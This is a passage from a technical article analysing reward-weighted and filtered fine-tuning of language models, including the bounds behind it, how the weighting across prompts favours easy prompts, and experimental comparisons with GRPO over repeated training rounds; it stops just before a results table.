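Training with linear weights maximises the lower bound on the expected reward described in the previous section. To prove the bound for one prompt, rewrite the expected reward as an average over the stored responses:

J(π) = E[ (π(y)/μ(y)) r(y) ], with y drawn from μ

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. To see this, take the difference u − 1 − log u. Its slope is 1 − 1/u, which is negative below u = 1 and positive above it, so the difference is smallest at u = 1, where it equals zero. Setting u = π(y)/μ(y) and multiplying by r(y), which must not be negative, gives

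J(π) ≥ E[ r(y) (1 + log(π(y)/μ(y))) ] = E[ r(y) log π(y) ] + C

where C = E[ r(y)(1 − log μ(y)) ] doesn't depend on π. The remaining term is the weighted log-likelihood with weight r.

The bound equals the expected reward when π = μ, so any policy that raises the bound above that value must have a higher expected reward than μ. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from μ, and on the hard prompt it is only 0.33 when the pass rate reaches 1.

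With 1-or-0 rewards, the loose bound does no harm on a single prompt because it is still highest at a pass rate of 1. With graded rewards, however, the looseness can make the improvement very small. If a model gives two responses equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the linear target gives them probabilities of 0.526 and 0.474. This raises the expected reward from 0.950 to 0.953, although always choosing the better response would earn 1.

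Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, who derived the bound in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, also tested linear weights on question answering. In their three-step conversations, a simulated user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve a problem, encouraged it to think harder and then asked for a final answer. They built 500 tasks from each of six datasets and ran each task three times at different sampling temperatures. GPT-4o rated every conversation from 0 to 10, and they used the rating divided by ten as the weight. They compared this method, ReFit, with fine-tuning on only the highest-rated conversations. They also tested SWiFt, which subtracts the task's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.

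The table gives the percentage of correct final answers when the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning:

| Dataset | Untrained | Filtered | Linear (ReFit) | Standardised (SWiFt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | 37.7 | 69.9 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 27.7 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 36.3 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 68.1 |
| SciQA (science) | 49.6 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 |
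| CoSQL (database queries) | 20.0 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| MathDial (mathematics) | 0.0 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Linear weights beat filtering here by 6 points on average. When the prompt didn't ask for written reasoning, the average difference across the same six datasets was less than 0.1 points. On MathDial in that setting, DPO reached 21.0% and linear weights 6.0%. SWiFt was more accurate than ReFit in ten of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in one. The proof above doesn't cover SWiFt, because the standardised rewards it uses are often negative.

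Some of the large gains over the untrained model may come from learning to state the final answer in a form that the grader recognises, since the untrained model's 27.7% on MMLU is barely better than guessing among four options. GPT-4o's ratings, which were the reward in training, didn't always rise with accuracy. On CoSQL with written reasoning, linear weights raised accuracy from 20% to 65% while the average rating fell from 5.65 to 4.91. The bound applies to the prompts in the data, given enough samples of each, so it doesn't rule out a result like this on a finite dataset or on new tasks.

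### Filtering as reinforcement learning

If the reward is 1 or 0, a linear weight keeps correct responses and drops wrong ones, so the same proof covers filtered fine-tuning. Qin and Springenberg use it to argue that supervised fine-tuning on curated data is a form of reinforcement learning, even without an explicit reward. Selecting the good examples implicitly gives them a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0, so training on the selection maximises a lower bound on the expected reward.

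If the curator can also grade the good examples, Qin and Springenberg suggest sampling the better ones more often. They set several quality thresholds and include an example once for each threshold it passes. In a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to complete a series of tasks, this raised the average score from 45.6 to 58.2.

Their other change tightens the bound. They replace π/μ in the inequality with π/q, where q is a distribution they choose, and obtain a log-likelihood weighted by r·q/μ. The bound is tight when π equals q, so they make q a slightly older copy of the model in training. A kept response then gets more weight if the model has become more likely to write it than μ was.

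Their toy example has two actions. The left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the right arm always gives 1. The data contain both actions equally often. Filtering leaves twice as many right pulls as left, so the fitted policy pulls right two-thirds of the time and has an expected reward of 5/6. If q is then set to this policy and the model is refitted, the odds of pulling right go from 2:1 to 4:1, then to 8:1, and the policy approaches always pulling right. Sampling afresh from each new policy and filtering again would give the same sequence, so importance weights can replace new rounds of sampling here.

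The example works because the same action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A deterministic checker always marks a particular text the same way, so every kept text has the same success rate. Exact importance weighting then favors no correct text over another and removes the pull back toward the proportions in μ. Qin and Springenberg warn that the policy can collapse onto a few responses and the ratios can grow very large for long texts. They clip or smooth the weights to limit this.

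Qin and Springenberg tested the variant on a language model by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples from a stronger model. It scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for plain fine-tuning on the same examples, a difference of three problems out of thirty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 64.1% compared with 60.6%. The two methods were nearly equal on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, at 94.8% and 94.4%. They had no access to the stronger model's probabilities, so they used those of the starting model in place of μ, and the weights were therefore not the ones in the derivation. *DRIFT* applies importance-weighted fine-tuning to conversations in which users give feedback over several turns, and it also keeps sampling separate from training.

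### Filtering against exponential weights

With a reward of 1 or 0, the exponential sets only the weight of wrong answers relative to correct ones. This relative weight is 13.5% at β = 0.5, but only 0.0045% at β = 0.1. On the hard prompt, the target pass rate at β = 0.1 is 0.9996, compared with 1 for filtering. The wrong answers that remain in the loss help keep the model near μ, but at β = 0.1 they have almost no effect.

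*RoiRL* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile, 2025) compared the two weightings at this temperature. Its method, also called RoiRL, runs repeated offline rounds without known answers. In each round, the model writes ten solutions to every problem. The most common final answer counts as correct, with ties broken at random, and the solutions that reach it get a reward of 1.

The vote can easily be wrong on hard problems. On the hard prompt of the running example, the single correct answer loses if two of the nine wrong answers agree, and training then reinforces a wrong answer. For the smallest model in the experiment, the initial vote was right on 57% of the training problems, compared with 24% for a single sampled answer.

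The researchers trained three small models on 400 problems from MATH500 and tested them on the other 100, among other benchmarks. Each run lasted up to fifteen rounds of three epochs. They stopped early if the accuracy of the vote on the training problems stopped improving, and reported the best round. Measuring that accuracy takes the true answers, so the procedure wasn't entirely free of labels. The comparison method was Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which uses the same voting reward with online GRPO and a KL penalty of β = 0.1. Accuracy on the 100 test problems, in per cent, was:

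| Model and way of answering | Untrained | TTRL | Exponential | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one answer | 23.9 | 29.8 | 60.4 | 58.7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning-4B, one answer | 16.0 | 22.5 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one answer | 29.5 | 39.4 | 25.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, vote of ten | 52.0 | 56.0 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning-4B, vote of ten | 35.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 |
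| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, vote of ten | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 |

Across all the benchmarks, including the training problems, filtering beat exponential weighting in 18 of 24 comparisons, lost five and tied one. It was also faster, because it doesn't train on the dropped answers. A round took about 6,550 seconds with filtering and 8,880 with exponential weights, while a TTRL epoch with the same number of samples took 17,020. The models learned to do more than reproduce the original vote, since a single answer from the Qwen model trained with filtering was right more often than a vote over ten answers from the untrained one.

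Since the two targets are nearly identical at β = 0.1, the gap between filtering and exponential weighting probably comes from the training process. If three answers in a batch of ten match the vote, exponential weighting gives the other seven almost no weight, so the model in effect learns from a batch of three. Filtering removes those seven beforehand and fills the batch with answers that match. The size of the weights probably matters less. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the usual optimisers adapt to the scale of the gradient, which partly compensates for badly scaled rewards.

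The Llama comparison also changes the learning rate along with the method. Filtering overfitted at the default learning rate, so Arzhantsev and colleagues reduced it twentyfold for that run only. The exponential run, at the default rate, also shows signs of overfitting. Its single-answer accuracy rose from 25.6% to 48.7% on the training problems but fell on the test problems. A fairer comparison would have tuned the learning rate for both.

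The exponential version also pursued a slightly different objective from TTRL's. TTRL's KL penalty always measures divergence from the starting model, whereas repeated exponential rounds keep sharpening the target. Arzhantsev and colleagues prove that RoiRL can match TTRL's objective if the exponent uses the *change* in a response's reward since the previous round. A response whose reward stayed the same then gets a weight of 1, and the sharpening stops. But their experiments used the ordinary exponential. During RoiRL training on Qwen, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell almost to zero, while under TTRL it stayed relatively high. They suggest that a lower learning rate or a different reward function might help.

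## Why raw rewards favour easy prompts

With the weight exp(r/β), a prompt's influence on training depends on how many of its stored answers are correct. At β = 0.5, the ten answers to the easy prompt have a combined weight of 67.5, compared with 16.4 for the hard prompt. The easy prompt therefore counts 4.1 times as much in the loss, although the model has much less left to learn from it.

Raw rewards give easy prompts more of the total weight. This imbalance has no effect on the first update from fresh samples, but it can have a large effect on the updates that follow.

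### The loss, prompt by prompt

Let w(x,y) be any non-negative weight. The total prompt weight is the mean weight of a prompt's responses:

W(x) = Σ μ(y|x) w(x,y)

The earlier fit to the tilted target relied on the identity μw = Wπ*. On one prompt, this makes the weighted loss equal to W(x) KL(π*‖π) plus a constant, and the factor W(x) changes only the scale. Over many prompts, each divergence keeps its own factor:

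weighted loss = average over x of W(x) · KL(π*‖π), plus a constant

Training therefore pulls the model toward a separate target on each prompt, weighted by W(x). For exponential weights, W(x) is the normaliser Z(x) from the derivation of the tilted target. *FERPO* (Sanokowski, Sarmadi and Khadiv, 2026), a paper on robot control, derives the same identity and points out that unlimited data would not remove the imbalance. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient version for linear weights, where W(x) is the mean reward.

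With rewards of 1 and 0, exponential weights give W = 1 − p + p·exp(1/β), and filtering gives W = p.

| Weighting | W, easy prompt | W, hard prompt | Ratio | Easy prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.58 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 60% |
| β = 1 | 2.55 | 1.17 | 2.2 | 68% |
| β = 0.5 | 6.75 | 1.64 | 4.1 | 80% |
| β = 0.25 | 49.2 | 6.36 | 7.7 | 89% |
| β = 0.1 | 19,824 | 2,204 | 9.0 | 90% |
| Filtering | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 90% |

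With raw weights, lowering the temperature separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply within a prompt, but it inevitably makes the weighting across prompts less equal.

Exponential weights limit the inequality between prompts. W always lies between 1 and exp(1/β), so at β = 0.5 no prompt can count more than 7.39 times as much as another. Filtering has no such limit, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 counts 90 times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.01, compared with 6.3 times under exponential weights at β = 0.5. A prompt with no correct samples drops out of the filtered data. *DART-Math* (2024) reports that this happened to over half of the hardest questions in one mathematics dataset.

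If the stored answers to a prompt are either all correct or all wrong, they all get the same weight (7.39 if correct, 1 if wrong), so the target is just μ. Such a prompt provides no contrast between correct and wrong answers, yet it gets the largest possible total weight when all its answers are correct.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that the filtered target maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on how far the policy moves from μ, measured by the χ² divergence. This result offers a way to interpret the imbalance under filtering. If a whole response is a single action, each prompt counts toward the limit in proportion to its successes, so moving a given distance from μ counts nine times as much on the easy prompt as on the hard one. On this reading, a large W(x) means that changing the model's behaviour on a prompt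 takes up more of the limit, whether or not there is anything to improve there.

### When the total weight matters

Multiplying KL(π*‖π) by a positive number doesn't change which π minimises it. If each prompt had its own copy of the model and training ran to convergence, the easy copy would reach a pass rate of 0.985 and the hard copy 0.45, whatever the values of W. The factor of 4.1 would only make the easy copy learn faster.

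In practice, a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Sanokowski and colleagues note that the weight W(x) can then change the direction of the overall gradient. If the network can't match every target, W(x) can also change which compromise is best. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this kind of weighting as a way to allocate the network's limited capacity, which hardly matters when the network can represent every target.

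The engineer stops training after a few epochs to keep the model from memorising the whole training file, which a large language model could probably do. If it did, every prompt would reach its target. When training stops early, every prompt is still some way from its target, and W(x) partly determines which ones are closest.

Work on robot control has mostly treated the factor as unimportant. Sanokowski and colleagues note that the practical loss used by Peng and colleagues omits the normaliser that appears in the derivation. *AWAC* (2020), which trains robot controllers with exponential advantage weights, argues that the omission is probably harmless because it changes how much each state counts but not which action is better in that state. The stored states already differ from those the new policy will visit, so preserving their proportions has little benefit. *Supported Trust Region Optimization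 for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes much the same argument.

The point about proportions doesn't apply to single-turn prompts, because a language model's policy doesn't affect which questions are in the training set the way a robot's policy affects which states the robot reaches. The engineer chose the mixture of questions, perhaps carefully, and W(x) changes it.

*AWAC* also reports an experiment in which the weights included an estimate of the normaliser, based on ten sampled actions per state. The success rate fell from 95% to 0% at opening a door, from 54% to 0% at moving an object, and from 98% to 84% at spinning a pen. The paper suggests that errors in the estimate outweighed the benefit of the correction. This is a good reason to be wary of noisy normalisers, but weak evidence that raw reward weights are safe. The *AWAC* weights already had a baseline in the exponent,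 and the estimates relied on a learned value function rather than a checker that scores the stored answers directly.

### The first step has no preference

Suppose the stored responses are fresh samples from the model itself, so that π = μ at the start. Then μ∇log π equals ∇π, and the expected gradient of the weighted log-likelihood on one prompt is

Σ μ(y|x) w(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ w(x,y) ∇π(y|x) = ∇( 1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(1/β) ) = ( exp(1/β) − 1 ) ∇p(x)

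The coefficient is the same for every prompt (6.39 at β = 0.5), so the first step, averaged over the prompts, follows the gradient of the average pass rate, as an ordinary policy gradient step does.

The factor of 4.1 cancels in the toy model from the first section, where one number sets the log-odds of success. On the easy prompt, the nine correct answers each have a slope of 0.1 and a weight of 7.39, so together they contribute 6.65. The wrong answer contributes −0.9. On the hard prompt, the one correct answer has a slope of 0.9 and contributes 6.65, while the nine wrong answers together contribute −0.9. The total is 5.75 for both prompts. The easy prompt has 4.1 times the weight, but the hard prompt's pass rate is 4.1 times as far from its target (0.351 compared with 0.085).

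The two totals match because 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from 0.5. In this toy model ∇p is p(1 − p), so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 would get a push 2.8 times as large as either of the other two. This bias toward prompts with pass rates near 0.5 comes from the policy gradient, and the exponential weights don't add to it or correct it.

Russo proves the corresponding result for filtering. The first step on fresh successful samples is the policy gradient divided by the overall success rate. That rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so dividing by it changes the size of the step but not the balance between prompts.

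Giving the two prompts equal total weight, by dividing each prompt's weights by its own W(x), would make the coefficient 0.95 on the easy prompt and 3.90 on the hard one. If the aim is to raise the average pass rate, and the engineer takes only one step per batch of fresh samples, raw weights already move the model in the right direction. Giving every prompt equal total weight is a deliberate choice to favour hard prompts.

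The result depends on the samples coming from π. Sampling at a temperature below 1, removing duplicates or dividing each log-probability by the length of the response would break the cancellation.

### Where the preference comes from

After the first step, π differs from μ, but the samples and their weights stay the same. As Russo puts it, the later updates are supervised steps toward the target of a frozen policy. They no longer follow the gradient of the current pass rate.

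Suppose training has raised the log-odds of success by 0.75 on both example prompts, so that the pass rates are 0.95 and 0.19. Fresh samples would now push the hard prompt 3.3 times as strongly as the easy one, because the hard prompt's pass rate has moved into a range where it rises faster. The stored samples push it only 1.8 times as strongly, so they favour the hard prompt less than gradient ascent on the average pass rate would.

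Prompts that the model has already solved can do more damage. Suppose the model always answers a third prompt correctly, using method A half the time and method B the other half. Suppose also that a single shared parameter raises the log-odds of both solving the hard prompt and using method B, so learning to solve the hard prompt makes method B more common everywhere. Because both methods are correct, a policy gradient from fresh samples on the third prompt would not counteract this change.

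The weighted loss resists it strongly. The stored answers to the solved prompt are split evenly between A and B, and the loss charges 7.39 times the KL divergence for departing from that split. Minimising the combined loss for the solved prompt and the hard prompt gives these pass rates on the hard one:

| Training data | Pass rate on the hard prompt |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 |
| Both prompts, raw weights | 0.13 |
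| Both prompts, equal total weight | 0.23 |
| Hard prompt alone | 0.45 |

The model has nothing left to learn from the solved prompt, yet that prompt still uses up most of the possible gain. The same resistance would be welcome if the change made the model start getting the solved prompt wrong. But raw weights tie the strength of this protection to the pass rate, so the engineer can't control it separately.

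W(x) measures how easy a prompt was for the behaviour policy, so if the samples came from a different model, the prompt may not be easy for the model being trained. Suppose the stored answers have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 as before, but the new model has a pass rate of 0.1 on both prompts. The policy gradient would push equally hard on both. The weighted loss pushes about ten times as hard on the first prompt as on the second, 5.98 against 0.58, from the first step. Some of this gap is reasonable, since the first prompt has a higher target. With equal total weights the ratio would be 2.5, and W(x) multiplies that by 4.1.

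The first-step result is an average over many possible samples, so it leaves out sampling noise. The solved prompt's gradient is zero on average, but ten samples usually split unevenly between the two methods. About a third of the time, the split is 7–3 or more lopsided. A 7–3 split produces a push of 7.39 × 0.2, or 1.48, toward whichever method came up more often. The expected push from the hard prompt, on the same scale, is 0.58.

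A prompt whose answers are all wrong produces the same kind of noise, but with a weight of 1, so raw weights make the noise from solved prompts 7.39 times as large. With fresh samples at every step, accidental splits average out over time. In a fixed file, the same splits recur every epoch, and only the variety of the prompts helps to cancel them. GRPO doesn't have this problem, because every advantage is zero in a group whose answers all earn the same reward.

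### The likelier of two correct answers

People also use "rich get richer" for an effect within a single prompt. If two answers earn the same reward, the policy gradient favours the one the model already gives more often. This would happen even with only one prompt in the training set, so it doesn't depend on W(x).

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give a formula for the rate. Let π₁ and π₂ be the probabilities of two rewarded answers to a prompt x, one of N prompts, and let V(x) be the pass rate. If each answer has its own adjustable score, and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, then

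d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (1/N) (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V(x))

The gradient raises an answer's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Two correct answers to the same prompt have the same advantage, 1 − V(x), so the likelier one's score rises faster. The gap between their scores widens until the pass rate gets close to 1.

Recall the hard prompt with two correct methods, a clumsy one that the model uses 8% of the time and an elegant one that it uses 2% of the time. The tilted target keeps their ratio at four to one. Following the policy gradient instead, with the wrong answers lumped together as one, gives a different path:

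| Pass rate | Clumsy to elegant, tilted target | Clumsy to elegant, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 4 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

Weighted log-likelihood falls between the two. Its first step on fresh samples is a policy gradient step and widens the gap in the same way. If training continues on the same samples, the model moves back toward the four-to-one target. Many short rounds with new samples therefore give results like those in the right-hand column, while a few rounds trained close to convergence give results like those in the middle one.

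Sampling noise can start the process even when neither answer is initially more likely. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's starting point shapes reinforcement learning, simulated a policy with one worse answer and two equally good ones that began with equal probability. Different runs ended up with very different mixtures, depending on which answer was sampled early. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made the runs differ less. Geodesic presents the simulation as an aid to intuition and says it doesn't prove the same thing happens in language models.

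The within-prompt effect can also slow the learning of a better answer. Wang and colleagues studied a single prompt with at least three possible answers, where the best answer starts out very rare and another is nearly as good. With new samples at every step, the policy gradient first moves almost all the probability to the second-best answer. This leaves the best answer with so little probability that it takes a very long time to recover. If its starting probability is x and there are K answers, the number of steps grows at least as fast as (1/x)^(K−1).

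Taking many steps on each batch avoids the detour. The reward-weighted target raises the odds of the best answer by a fixed factor no matter how rare it is, and a model that fits the target closely gets most of that increase. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable number of steps per batch, the total grows no faster than (1/x) log(1/x). In one simulation with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, the single-step method stalled at the second-best answer, while 512 steps per batch led steadily to the best one.

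So repeated steps can help a rare answer within one prompt, even though they strengthen the pull of easy prompts. But the theorem assumes exact averages, and an answer too rare to appear in the samples gets no help. The theorem also requires a second-best answer with a reward between the best and the rest, which can't exist if the checker returns only 1 or 0.

### What sharing parameters does

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates effects within a prompt from effects that spread between prompts. They trained a small transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. There were 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every prompt, and in others it was the same for several prompts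 or all 64. The number of mistakes in the checker stayed the same.

They then trained the model with the policy gradient and measured what fraction of the rewarded probability went to wrong answers. Before training, this fraction was 0.128. When each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, it fell to 0.025. When all the prompts shared one accepted wrong answer, it averaged 0.160, and true accuracy dropped from 0.974 to 0.840.

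This happens because every prompt on which the model sometimes gives a particular wrong answer affects that answer's probability. Training raises the probability if the answer is accepted on that prompt and lowers it if the answer is rejected. If the answer is accepted on only one prompt, the others can outweigh it, but if it is accepted on all of them, no prompt lowers its probability.

To test this, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer, starting from the same checkpoint, and the pattern disappeared. With shared parameters, the fraction rose by 0.021 each time the number of prompts with the same wrong answer doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even when all the prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the copies kept a true accuracy of 0.959.

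The difference between shared and separate parameters is well supported, but whether training raises or lowers the fraction overall is less certain. When every prompt accepted the same wrong answer, the fraction's final value ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across ten random seeds, and a learning rate three times higher produced a large increase in all ten. Most of the runs also used the Adam optimiser, to which the formula for two rewarded answers doesn't strictly apply.

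The experiment used a policy gradient with a baseline, so it doesn't measure the effect of W(x). It does confirm the condition that W(x) needs in order to matter, which is that one prompt's update reaches another through shared parameters. The same reasoning shows where W(x) enters. After a small gradient step on the weighted loss, the log-probability of an answer y to prompt x changes in proportion to

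(1/N) Σₓ′ W(x′) Σ_y′ ( π*(y′|x′) − π(y′|x′) ) K(x,y; x′,y′)

Here K is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y|x) and log π(y′|x′), which measures how much raising one log-probability raises the other. K is zero between different prompts if they have separate parameters, so only the term for x remains. When prompts share parameters, every other prompt also adds a term, multiplied by that prompt's total weight. If the gap between model and target and the overlap in gradients are the same for both, the easy prompt changes the model's answers to other prompts 4.1 times as much as the hard one does.

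## How the imbalance shows in data and in repeated training

An engineer can check whether easy prompts dominate a training run by grouping the prompts by pass rate and comparing each group's share of the prompts with its share of the training data. The second share is measured by the number of kept answers in filtered fine-tuning and by total weight when the weights are exponential.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports how often a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model failed on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%. If the rest have an average pass rate of 0.5, the bands divide the training data like this:

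| Band | Share of prompts | Share of kept answers | Share of weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always solved | 40% | 66% | 60% |
| Sometimes solved | 42% | 34% | 36% |
| Almost never solved | 18% | 0% | 4% |

Filtering would take two thirds of the training data from problems the model can already solve. *Better, Faster* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning models that made ten attempts at each problem. Most of the kept answers were to easy problems, and few were to hard ones.

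An engineer should also split accuracy on held-out problems by difficulty, since a gain on easy problems can hide a loss on hard ones. Counting the prompts with no correct sample also helps, but the count depends heavily on the number of samples per prompt. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 has a 90% chance of yielding no correct answer in ten samples, but only a 15% chance in 192.

In repeated training, it also helps to track the average response length in each difficulty band, because a model can stop writing out its reasoning on hard problems while its overall accuracy still looks good. The bands should be based on the starting model and stay fixed. If the engineer re-sorts the prompts every round, the easy band grows whenever the model improves, even if nothing is wrong.

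### Filtering and GRPO on hard problems

Chaudhry compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO and reported most of these measurements. Each problem in the counting task gives a range of integers, applies some filters and transformations, and asks for a single number such as a count, sum or median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with both methods on three sets of prompts, which made six arms, with three runs of each:

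- The easy set had 100 easy problems.
- The mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- The curated set had the 73 problems from the mixed set that the base model answered correctly between one and seven times in eight attempts.

For filtering, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model, removed exact duplicates and trained on the remaining correct answers for several epochs. Chaudhry also tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for filtering on each set, while using one recipe from earlier work for GRPO.

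The 34 hard prompts among the 100 in the mixed set supplied 595 of the 7,961 kept answers, or 7.5%. If those counts reflect the true pass rates, exponential weights at β = 0.5 would have given the hard prompts about 15% of the total weight, less than half their 34% share of the prompts. Five of the 100 prompts had no correct answer in 192 attempts.

Accuracy on the test problems, in per cent, was:

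| Model | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.0 | 67.3 |
| Filtering, range over the three sets | 23.3–29.7 | 65.9–69.6 |
| GRPO, easy set | 40.7 | 74.3 |
| GRPO, curated set | 52.7 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, mixed set | 58.0 | 78.8 |

On easy test problems, the base model scored 92% and all six arms scored between 92% and 97%, so nearly all the difference between the methods is on harder problems. The GRPO scores on hard problems are probably a little low, because on the mixed and curated sets about 13% of GRPO's answers to those problems hit the length limit and counted as wrong.

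These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. With random sampling, filtering did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. But a control run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so the gain from filtering may come mostly from better answer formatting.

### Why the gap is not a measure of weighting

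The small share of hard prompts, 7.5%, can't fully explain filtering's poor result. GRPO trained on the easy set, which had no hard prompts, reached 40.7% on hard test problems, well above every filtered model.

GRPO also learns from wrong answers and draws fresh samples at every step. On the curated set, it had a higher learning rate and more samples. Chaudhry's experiment doesn't separate the effects of most of these differences.

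Before training, Chaudhry predicted that filtering on the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, the resulting model scored 2.7 points lower than the one trained by filtering on the mixed set. Evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, so this is evidence that curation didn't help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

Curation removed seven easy prompts and twenty hard ones, but the number of answers kept for each remaining prompt still followed its pass rate, so the curated set didn't test equal weighting either. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per prompt or balancing difficulty levels might narrow the gap, but didn't have the computing budget to test this.

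Fresh samples probably explain some of the gap, since repeated filtering recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points on the curated prompts, but the repeated version also took more training steps and used more answers. All these results come from one model and one synthetic task, and the three filtering runs in each arm used the same stored samples.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) compared GRPO with filtering that used fresh samples throughout training. They trained a model from scratch to reduce a string of symbols to a single symbol using fixed rules, so a program could check every step. The model trained with filtering improved faster at first and then levelled off, while the GRPO model kept improving and had its largest lead on the hardest problems. The model trained with filtering also took many more invalid steps.

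Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that filtering trains the model to copy everything in a correct answer, including any invalid steps, whereas GRPO discourages steps that are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. But if each batch of fresh samples is used for only one update, both methods update the model in the same average direction on any single prompt, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Any advantage from using wrong answers would then have to come from less noisy updates or from the way GRPO scales each prompt's update. That scaling is a kind of weighting, so this experiment doesn't isolate weighting either.

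### How the imbalance grows over rounds

Experiments with real models have found that repeated training increases the imbalance. If every update reached its target, repeated training would shrink it instead. At β = 0.5, the easy prompt's share of the correct answers would then fall from 90% in the first round to 69% in the second and 54% in the third, as the model improved on the hard prompt.

In an early example, *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) ran repeated rounds of filtered fine-tuning on mathematics questions with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per question, three of the models ended up worse than after ordinary training on human solutions.

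The kept answers were shorter than the human solutions and came disproportionately from easy questions. Ding and colleagues call it "tail narrowing" when questions that the model rarely solves gradually disappear from the data. Accuracy rose when they added a human solution for every question with no correct sample. This suggests that losing those questions had limited the models' accuracy, but the human solutions also gave the models new information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

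Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*. "Matthew effect" is a sociologist's term for the rich getting richer. The team trained Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct on 7,183 mathematics questions for five rounds. In each round, they restarted from the original model and trained it on correct answers sampled from the latest model. They sampled 64 answers per question to sort the questions into five difficulty levels of roughly equal size.

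The easiest level supplied 51.1% of the kept answers and the hardest only 1.5%. Over the rounds, the share of the data from questions the model got right every time grew, and the share from questions it got right one time in four shrank. Some of that shift would happen with any improving model, because it learns to get more questions right every time.

The change in response length is harder to dismiss. In the first round, harder questions got longer answers. By the fifth round, the average answer to the hardest questions had shrunk by 56.5% to 136 tokens, shorter than at any other difficulty level, while answers to the easiest questions had barely changed. The filter checks only the final answer, and some of the questions are multiple choice, so a lucky guess with no reasoning can pass and enter the next round's training data.

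Sampling more answers for every question didn't fix the problem. A model trained with 16 samples per question scored 3.89 points higher than one trained with 4 after one round, but 0.39 points lower after five rounds.

### Equal numbers of answers per prompt

The imbalance under filtering comes from the number of kept answers, so an engineer can correct it by changing the data and leaving the loss alone. The running example shows what some of the options cost. The table assumes that the first ten answers include nine correct ones for the easy prompt and one for the hard prompt, and that any further samples succeed at the average rate:

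| Repair | Answers sampled | Kept, easy prompt | Kept, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Keep at most one answer per prompt | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat answers up to nine | 20 | 9 | 9 copies of one answer |
| One extra sample for each failure | 30 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| Five times as many samples on the hard prompt | 60 | 9 | 5 |
| Sample until nine answers are correct | 100 | 9 | 9 |

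Capping the number of answers per prompt requires no extra sampling, but it discards correct answers. Repetition keeps them all, but the model trains repeatedly on the same few solutions to hard problems. Both methods give the prompts equal influence, much as dividing by W(x) would, but they don't help with prompts that have no correct answers.

Drawing one extra sample for each failure lowers the ratio of easy to hard answers kept only from 9 to about 5. The hard prompt gets nine extra samples and the easy prompt gets one, but each prompt gains 0.9 correct answers on average, because a sample is nine times as likely to succeed on the easy prompt.

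Guo and colleagues tested a cap of four answers, repetition and extra samples for failures. They also tried restarting the model partway through its own correct solutions to questions it rarely solved, so that it would find new ways to finish them. The table shows the change in average accuracy over three tests, in percentage points, compared with plain filtering after the last round:

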